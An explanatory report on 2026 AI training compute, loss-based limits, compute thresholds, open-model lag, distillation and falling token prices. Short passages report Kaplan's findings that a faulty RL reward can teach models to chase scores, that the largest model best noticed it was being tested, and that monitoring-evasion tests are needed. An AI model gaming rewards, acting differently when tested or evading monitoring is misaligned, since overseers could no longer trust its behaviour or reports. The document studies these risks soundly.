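| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

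These losses for Claude are about a third of OpenAI's, but the figures are not directly comparable. The two companies use different test data, and Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into many more pieces (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The later pieces of a word are usually easy to guess from the earlier ones, so they lower the average loss.

The released models show only a mild version of the sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026. Their loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.016 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Loss fell faster for the internal models, from 0.238 to 0.225 in three months, or about 0.05 a year. That is a drop of roughly a fifth a year, much like OpenAI's pace in 2026, but three months is a very short period.

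In an update to its analysis, METR also finds a speed-up at Anthropic, though it is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, in which OpenAI had a backlog to release.

The table also shows how much the later stages of training add to a model's score. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 have nearly the same loss, 0.238 and 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, with almost no change in loss.

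### How much compute Claude takes to train

Anthropic published no compute figure for any single model, but Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief architect, said that most of the "Claude models we released this year", including "ones that have pushed ...", used at most 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan's article, many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the 10^26 figure includes RL and other later training.

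Anthropic's releases include smaller models such as Haiku and Sonnet, so "most" of them could easily fall under the ceiling. Surprisingly, some models under the ceiling also advanced the frontier. Anthropic did not name them, but in a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that they are Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. He thinks the wording is consistent with a higher figure for the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. The statement does not cover unreleased models.

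When developers count the compute for a single training run, they usually also leave out the compute used to train any larger model whose output the new model learned from. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5's output.

GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than nine times this ceiling. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, slightly below Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. However, the two Claude models may both be exceptions to the ceiling, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public one, so these scores don't establish that Anthropic gets the same result from a ninth of the compute.

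The figure for GPT-6 Astra is an outside estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. McCandlish says outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Nesov, for instance, had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models.

Kaplan concludes from Anthropic's experience that better methods have dominated recent gains in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence for the first claim, because it does not show how fast Claude's training compute grew. That compute could have grown tenfold since 2024 and still be below the ceiling. The second claim is only about single runs, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a great deal of it.

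### A shared limit based on loss

Both companies published their curves as part of an argument about how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In his view, loss sums up general ability in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before the RL stage, so they could use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for.

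Kaplan agrees with the aim but objects to using loss as the measure, first because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning (RL). A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss but is the weaker model.

He also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse without harming the final product by changing the learning rate near the end of pretraining or by training partly on a different objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a bad figure would not hurt sales. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

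Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards heavier RL on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. One faulty reward among thousands of RL tasks can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and scored each for misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

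In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a loss limit as flawed but useful. Their extreme example of manipulation is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch such blatant manipulation. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. If the limit was later lifted or broken, a lab could apply all these methods at once and return almost to the original trend. If gw is right about OpenAI, something like this has already happened once by accident.

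They support the proposal anyway, because even a temporary delay would provide more time. Ivanov's result suggests that the delay would be partial. If his open-weight trend holds for the leading labs, progress would continue at about half speed under a fixed limit on loss.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count a model as a frontier model, and apply safety duties, above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If most of this year's Claude models are below that threshold, it misses some of the most capable models it was meant to capture. The practical effect depends on whether a duty applies to each model separately or to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold.

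Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would cover more of its own models, so the proposal isn't self-serving in the obvious way. But a lower threshold has the same weakness, because each improvement in methods lets developers train a stronger model without crossing it. By the rule of thumb, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under 10^25.

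This problem is harder for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier and that any pause would have to be shorter.

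Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods need about a third as much compute. A developer using those methods would still need around 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

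## Can developers with fewer chips keep up?

Only a handful of companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but developers with far less computing power have stayed within months of them on most benchmarks since 2023. One reason is that as better methods spread, everyone can match older models at lower cost. Followers can also train on the output of stronger models, an option the leaders lack.

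### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

The best-known follower is DeepSeek, whose models unsettled Nvidia's investors in January 2025. V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, 96% of them for pretraining. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million.

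Many people compared that figure with the whole budget of an American lab, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. SemiAnalysis points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, while Anthropic raised billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* likewise objects to the public reaction rather than to DeepSeek's own account. The figure also can't include the cost of the early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning, because the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's later training are far too few to have produced that model as well.

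DeepSeek's reported numbers for the training run itself are consistent, although some people suspected the company of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI calculated that 2,048 chips running for 55 days would have needed to reach only about 23% of their peak speed to train V3, so the reported time is, if anything, long. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied existing formulas to V3's size and data and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure.

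GPT-4 is a better starting point than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for measuring the trend that led to V3. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 on a similar amount of text, as Willison noted, which makes V3 look like a sudden leap. But Llama was a dense model, and other labs had already moved on from that design. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023, while V3 took about a sixth of that compute and scored 133 twenty-one months later. If ten times the pretraining compute adds about 11 points, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 suggested, the seven extra points are equivalent to roughly another factor of 4.5 in compute.

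The total efficiency gain is then about 28×, or between 6× and 7× a year. That is close to the 6× in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and somewhat above the 4× that SemiAnalysis gave as the trend at the time, as quoted in Overclock3D's *Researchers reveal real development costs of DeepSeek*. The conversion from points to compute is rough, but the result shows no sign of a break in the trend. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

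DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, from V3 at little extra cost. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training cost about $1 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, gives lower figures. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total, which excludes trial runs with a smaller model, is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price.

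DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks DeepSeek reported for both. Users paid $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so the price gap is weak evidence of how much computation each model needed.

### How large is the gap now?

Most current estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that is meant for comparisons over time.

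Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. By the same method, the lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 95 days for Kimi K3.

Developers can lag for reasons other than a shortage of chips. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out on 1 December. Amazon spends more on data centres in a week than Moonshot earns in a year, yet Ergo was about three months behind Moonshot's model. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a rough guide to what a developer can do with few chips.

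A single release can change the gap by months, so an average is more informative. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with past record-setting closed models and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has probably grown only slightly, if at all.

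The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index at that time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

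Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a clear example because several groups, including the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared it with closed models. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the gap on another Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
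|---|---|---|
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

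AISI's results suggest that open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so followers had narrowed the gap somewhat by the summer of 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has stayed roughly the same since then. Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights.

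### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag, since the makers of these models seem to tune more aggressively for such tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. These figures are approximate because they rest on only about 110 data points in total, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

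Epoch AI also tested six models on eleven ordinary tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and analysing data. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, and the open-weight ones struggled even with those.

Raschka and Epoch AI also leave out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's internal ones, so the gap between labs is larger than the gap between their products.

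A fixed set of benchmarks can also make the gap appear to close over time, because two models that both score close to 100% look equally good. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

Other measurements exaggerate the gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before publishing the weights, so a low cybersecurity score would partly reflect the company's caution. Moonshot also offered the model through its own service eleven days before it released the weights. Counted from that earlier date, the model was only 53 days behind on Raschka's measure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it came within three points of the leader on the main Artificial Analysis index at launch.

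Developers with fewer chips lag by three to four months on well-known benchmarks, but six to ten months seems a better guess for unfamiliar or long tasks.

### How distillation works

Followers sometimes match a leader's score with much less compute than general improvements in methods would explain. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Five and a half months later, in January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, about 11 times less. Even if efficiency improves 10× a year, better methods would cut the compute needed by only about 3× in that time. Epoch AI rates the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, so much of the difference may be error, but distillation could also account for some of it.

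Distillation, or training on another model's output, has four main steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks and everyday questions.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them. The developer saves the answers and, if it can see them, the teacher's reasoning steps.
3. Programs check the answers and discard the wrong ones. For maths and code this is often automatic.
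4. The developer trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text token by token, just as in pretraining.

The saving comes mostly from the last step. A worked solution gives the student model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL gives it one score for a whole attempt. The student doesn't have to find the solution by trial and error, because the teacher has already found it.

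DeepSeek used this method internally. To make R1, it fine-tuned V3 in two passes over about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning samples produced by an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI assumes an average of 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. Two passes would take about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. At the speed of the V3 run, that would be about 2,300 chip-hours, compared with the 101,000 used to train R1-Zero, which developed this kind of reasoning through RL.

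A developer without a good teacher model can pay for access to someone else's. Claude Opus 5.5's output is priced at $20 per million tokens, so 6.4 billion tokens would cost $128,000. That output might not include the model's full reasoning. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI might want to keep its models' reasoning secret because this kind of fine-tuning is powerful.

Distillation makes a follower partly dependent on the leader. The follower can't collect examples of an ability until some teacher model has it, and gathering the data and training on them then adds a further delay. If the leader hides its model's reasoning, blocks suspicious accounts or delays a release, the follower has to wait longer or discover more for itself.

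The dependence is only partial because a student can sometimes surpass its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem once in ten attempts and the developer keeps only the correct attempt, the student trains on better answers than the teacher usually gives. The developer can also combine several teachers and continue with its own RL. Distillation still needs a good base model, which the developer has to pretrain.

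### Is it still happening?

American companies and agencies say it is. The opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a wave of accusations against Chinese developers in the late summer and autumn of 2026. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took up the issue, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts against distillation.

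Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 was a copy, crediting its own work on the optimiser, attention and mixture of experts. When Chinese labs released no flagship model for more than two months after K3, some observers took this as proof that the American labs' new defences had stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. 佘 sees the release of K3.1 Pro, after the defences were tightened, as the clearest evidence against the theory that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

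That argument counts against the extreme version of the theory, but distillation could still have played a smaller role. Moonshot could have collected data before the defences went up, and a new architecture saves compute in pretraining, while distillation mostly saves it afterwards. Maier says K3.1 Pro appears to be the same base model as K3 with much more RL. Both Moonshot's own training tasks and another model's answers would be useful during RL, so we can't tell from the release how much of either Moonshot used.

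佘 also takes for granted that Chinese labs have relatively little computing power and money. From late July until the release of K3.1 Pro, those labs released only fast, cheap "Flash" models. A chip shortage could explain this, but so could a lack of good training examples or the timing of larger projects.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose fast links between neighbouring chips had less than half the speed of the H100's. Epoch AI estimated that sending data between the model's experts could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by moving data while the chips were calculating and by arranging for experts on nearby chips to work together. Even so, the run used less than half of the cluster's peak computing speed.

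Money limits how far such work can go. Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-run race depends more on economics than on ability. It also predicts that closed labs will pull ahead where they can run RL directly on feedback from their many users, which developers that only publish weights don't get.

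### Two effects of cheaper training

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better methods and chips making training cheaper. More developers can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Through the performance effect, every developer, including those who spend the most, also gets a better model for the money it already spends.

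An ability can spread widely while the same few companies keep reaching new ones first. This assumes that the leaders keep spending more and that extra compute keeps producing useful abilities. If so, a cheap copy of last year's model doesn't threaten the leader's position, though it does mean that a dangerous ability won't stay with the leader for long. Interconnects describes this pattern in the market, where open models make each task much cheaper after closed models have moved on to more valuable ones.

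### The "meek models" argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT questioned whether extra compute will keep giving developers a useful lead. They compared a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips and methods. Because each increase in compute reduces the loss by less, the frontier developer's model approaches the limit of improvement first, and the meek developer's model slowly catches up.

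Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a successor by an overlapping team, restate the argument as a formula. If both start with the same effective compute C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is

ΔL = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_i·g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α)

Here g_a is the yearly improvement in methods and data, g_h the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, and g_i the yearly growth in the leader's spending. A and α are the constants of the scaling law. The key assumption is that both developers get the full benefit of g_a and g_h.

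Suppose the leader and the follower both begin with a removable loss of 0.4, and α is 0.15. Methods improve 3× a year, and chips give 1.3× as much computing per dollar each year. The leader's spending grows 3.3× a year, while the follower's stays flat. The leader's training compute then grows 4.3× a year, the historical rate. Its effective compute grows about 13× a year, and the follower's grows 3.9×.

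| After | Leader's compute relative to follower's | Gap in loss | Follower's lag | Task length, follower and leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3× | 0.054 | 6 months | 1.2 and 1.5 hours |
| 3 years | 36× | 0.090 | 17 months | 1.8 and 3.2 hours |
| 5 years | 400× | 0.085 | 28 months | 2.8 and 6.8 hours |
| 10 years | 157,000× | 0.043 | 56 months | 7.7 and 46 hours |

The gap in loss between the leader and the follower peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks towards zero, as the meek-models argument predicts. But the follower's lag in time keeps growing, by almost six months a year.

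The last column shows the length of the tasks that each model can complete half the time, starting from one hour for both. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model in which a task consists of n steps and the model fails at each with probability ε. For a success rate q, the longest possible task is then

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

With q at 50%, an error rate of 1% per step allows about 69 steps, and 0.5% allows about 138. The error rate is roughly proportional to the removable part of the loss, so halving that part doubles the length of task a model can complete. Real task lengths have grown much faster than in this table, partly because of RL, so only the pattern matters here.

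The ten-year row is also unrealistic, because a leader that started with $100 million a year would have to spend almost $16 trillion in year ten. So in this example, the gap in loss would become small only after the leader could no longer keep increasing its spending at this rate.

### It depends on what counts as better

Fogelson and colleagues turn the difference between the table's columns into a general rule. Let P(C) be any score that never falls as effective compute C grows. They call the score "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1, the gap

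P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀)

goes to zero as t increases. Otherwise the score is "mighty". They prove that every score with an upper limit is meek. For a score without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), provided that its growth is reasonably smooth. That is extremely slow, so in practice most unlimited scores are mighty.

Nearly every benchmark with a maximum of 100% is therefore meek, while the length of tasks a model can complete is mighty, even though both can follow from the same underlying error rate. The ECI is also mighty, because it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, the gap in points would widen by the same amount each year for as long as the leader's compute kept growing faster than its rivals'.

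A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra computing power doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps someone who wants to beat the strongest other program. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI agent's work every hour will eventually find a cheap model as good as an expensive one, but a programmer who wants to leave an agent alone for as long as possible will still prefer the leading developer's model.

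The disagreement with Pilz, Heim and Brown is therefore more about what improvement is worth than about how models improve. Developers who trail the leaders will eventually have almost all the capabilities that matter if most valuable work has a standard beyond which nobody pays for better results. But a small lead can stay valuable indefinitely if users always pay for longer or harder tasks, or if a contract goes only to the best model.

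Neither theory fully describes today's followers. In the worked example the lag grows every year, but the average lag measured by Epoch AI has stayed at about three or four months since 2023. One reason is that real followers' budgets also grow, so they are not "meek" in the theory's sense. DeepSeek's training compute roughly tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2× a year. The formula also omits distillation, which becomes more useful as the leader's model improves.

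The formula can also be used to check whether the measured gaps are plausible. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13× a year, a follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute should be about eleven months behind. If methods improve 10× a year instead of 3×, the gap should be about seven months. Both estimates are closer to the eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks than to the three or four measured on public ones. The gap on public benchmarks could be smaller because distillation helps followers catch up, or because their models are somewhat weaker than their public scores suggest.

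The theory is weakest in assuming that everyone shares the same improvements, because companies keep some of their best methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy only slows the convergence, as long as some progress still reaches everyone. They are right about the long run, but the gap can widen for years first, as it does in the table. A method that works better at large scale has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending.

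The theory implies that export controls on chips delay the restricted developers where performance has a natural limit and create a lasting gap where it doesn't. Many dangerous abilities have something like a limit, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. A stronger closed model doesn't make those attacks less effective, though it may help defenders find the flaws and distribute the patches sooner.

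## What do leading labs do with efficiency gains?

When a better method halves the compute a task takes, a lab can buy half as many chips or do twice as much with the chips it has. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025, after DeepSeek published its low training cost, were betting that labs would buy fewer chips. So far labs have mostly chosen to do more, though by late 2026 customers had become less willing to pay for it.

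### The rebound effect

In 1865, the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call it a rebound effect when extra use offsets part of a saving, and the Jevons paradox when extra use exceeds the saving. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises.

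Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, each taking one chip-hour, and a new method cuts that to a tenth of a chip-hour. If the company then runs 5,000 tasks a day, it needs 500 chip-hours, half as many as before. At 10,000 tasks it needs the original 1,000, and at 30,000 it needs 3,000. Total compute rises only if use grows more than tenfold.

How strongly use responds to price is the price elasticity of demand, here written ε. If the compute per task falls by a factor k, the price falls in proportion and ε stays constant, then use grows by k^ε and total compute changes by k^(ε−1). For a tenfold saving:

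| Elasticity | Growth in use | Change in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | none |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 100× | 10× |

### Chip sales and usage since January 2025

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Revenue from data centres rose 110%. These figures don't prove a rebound, because sales might have grown even faster without better methods and because customers order chips for demand they expect later.

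Chip rents are better evidence because they reflect what people will pay to use a chip now. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. The stock of chips was also growing quickly. If better methods had left many chips idle, rents should have fallen.

Paid token use on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token fell 83%, and total spending rose 7.6-fold. If lower prices explained all the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2. But OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison,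 use rose 39% and spending did not grow.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the price elasticity of demand for tokens as falling ever closer to zero, which overstates the change. At zero, customers would not use more tokens when prices fell, whereas flat spending with fast-growing use means an elasticity of about one.

Other data also show spending slowing. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Ramp, which manages corporate spending, found that its customers' spending on tokens was flat in August and September while their use kept rising. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, later said that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

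Older studies had already suggested a modest effect. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run elasticity just above one and saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. It finds some sign of the paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began to use for far more tasks.

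None of these figures isolates the effect of price very well. Models improved and new customers arrived while prices fell, and either change would have raised use even if prices had stayed the same.

Spending can also understate growth in the demand for chips. If a provider halves its price by accepting a lower profit, and its customers then use twice as many tokens, spending stays flat but the provider needs twice as many chips. Token counts overstate the growth, because many of the new tokens take little computation. Agents reread long records of their own work, and providers store the intermediate results instead of computing them again. The evidence for a rebound in computing is fairly strong, mainly because of the rents, but the evidence for a rebound in revenue has weakened since the summer.

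### How fast prices fall at fixed performance

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to the best recent estimate. The estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), an Epoch AI study that tracks the cheapest way to reach each score over time on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill.

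The summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example of falling prices. One of OpenAI's o3 models, released in January 2025, scored 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors and better technology bring the price down.

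In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They combined the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and kept only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them. They then repeated the analysis for open-weight models alone. Any company can run those models, so competition limits providers' profit margins. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which cuts costs by about 30% a year (a factor of 1.43).

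| Yearly fall in price at fixed performance | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The remaining factor of about 3× a year is their estimate of algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. It matches the usual estimate of 3× for pretraining, but their figure is for the cost of answering questions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

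The 3× estimate is also uncertain, with 90% intervals from about 1.4× to 8×, and it depends on which models are included. When the researchers included every open-weight model in their data, the rate after removing the effect of hardware was 1.9× on maths and 0.85× on science. The science figure would mean that prices at fixed performance rose slightly. They expect this lower result because many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these tests do not cover. Even so, the 3× applies to the most cost-effective models rather than the typical one.

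In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts. Another reader, Mira, expects the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, since it also includes failed attempts and the time of the person who checks the result. Both objections seem right, and they matter more for forecasts of AI's economic effects than for estimates of how fast methods improve.

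### Why the best model need not get cheaper

The price of last year's performance can fall sharply while the best model gets more expensive to use. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes 10× cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100× as much inference, so reaching the new record costs 10× as much as reaching the old one did. In their data, the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one test of o3 at its highest setting.

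The share of progress that depended on higher spending varies by subject. On the science questions, scores rose about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. On maths and programming the difference was small, possibly because RL improved those skills without directly raising the cost of an answer. The programming result is based on very few models.

Customers have also spent some of their savings on better models. A later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, finds that the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The abstract of a talk by Andrey Fradkin, in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also reports that the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence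 fell.

That changed in 2026. By October, Silicon Data's index of token prices had fallen 54% from its peak in late May, and Ramp's index, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% from its peak in February. Phillips cites price cuts, a shift to cheap open-weight models and more reuse of stored results. Customers seem to have started keeping more of the savings instead of spending them on stronger models.

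Cheaper tokens do not always make a job cheaper, however. The average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). If the price per token had halved over that period, the average request would still cost about 44% more. The paper does not establish that falling prices caused the growth. Its estimates of how request length responds to price are close to zero and differ in sign, while more capable models clearly attract more complex work.

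### What a lab can do with a saving

Consider a lab that plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP and then finds a method that needs only a quarter of the compute. It has several options:

| Choice | What the lab gets | Demand for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planned model and stop | The same model for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Falls |
| Spend the full budget anyway | A model that would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Unchanged |
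| More RL | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for practice on tasks | Unchanged |
| More experiments | 75 test runs of 10^24 FLOP each | Unchanged |
| A smaller model, trained on more text | The planned performance at a lower cost per answer | Depends on how much use grows |

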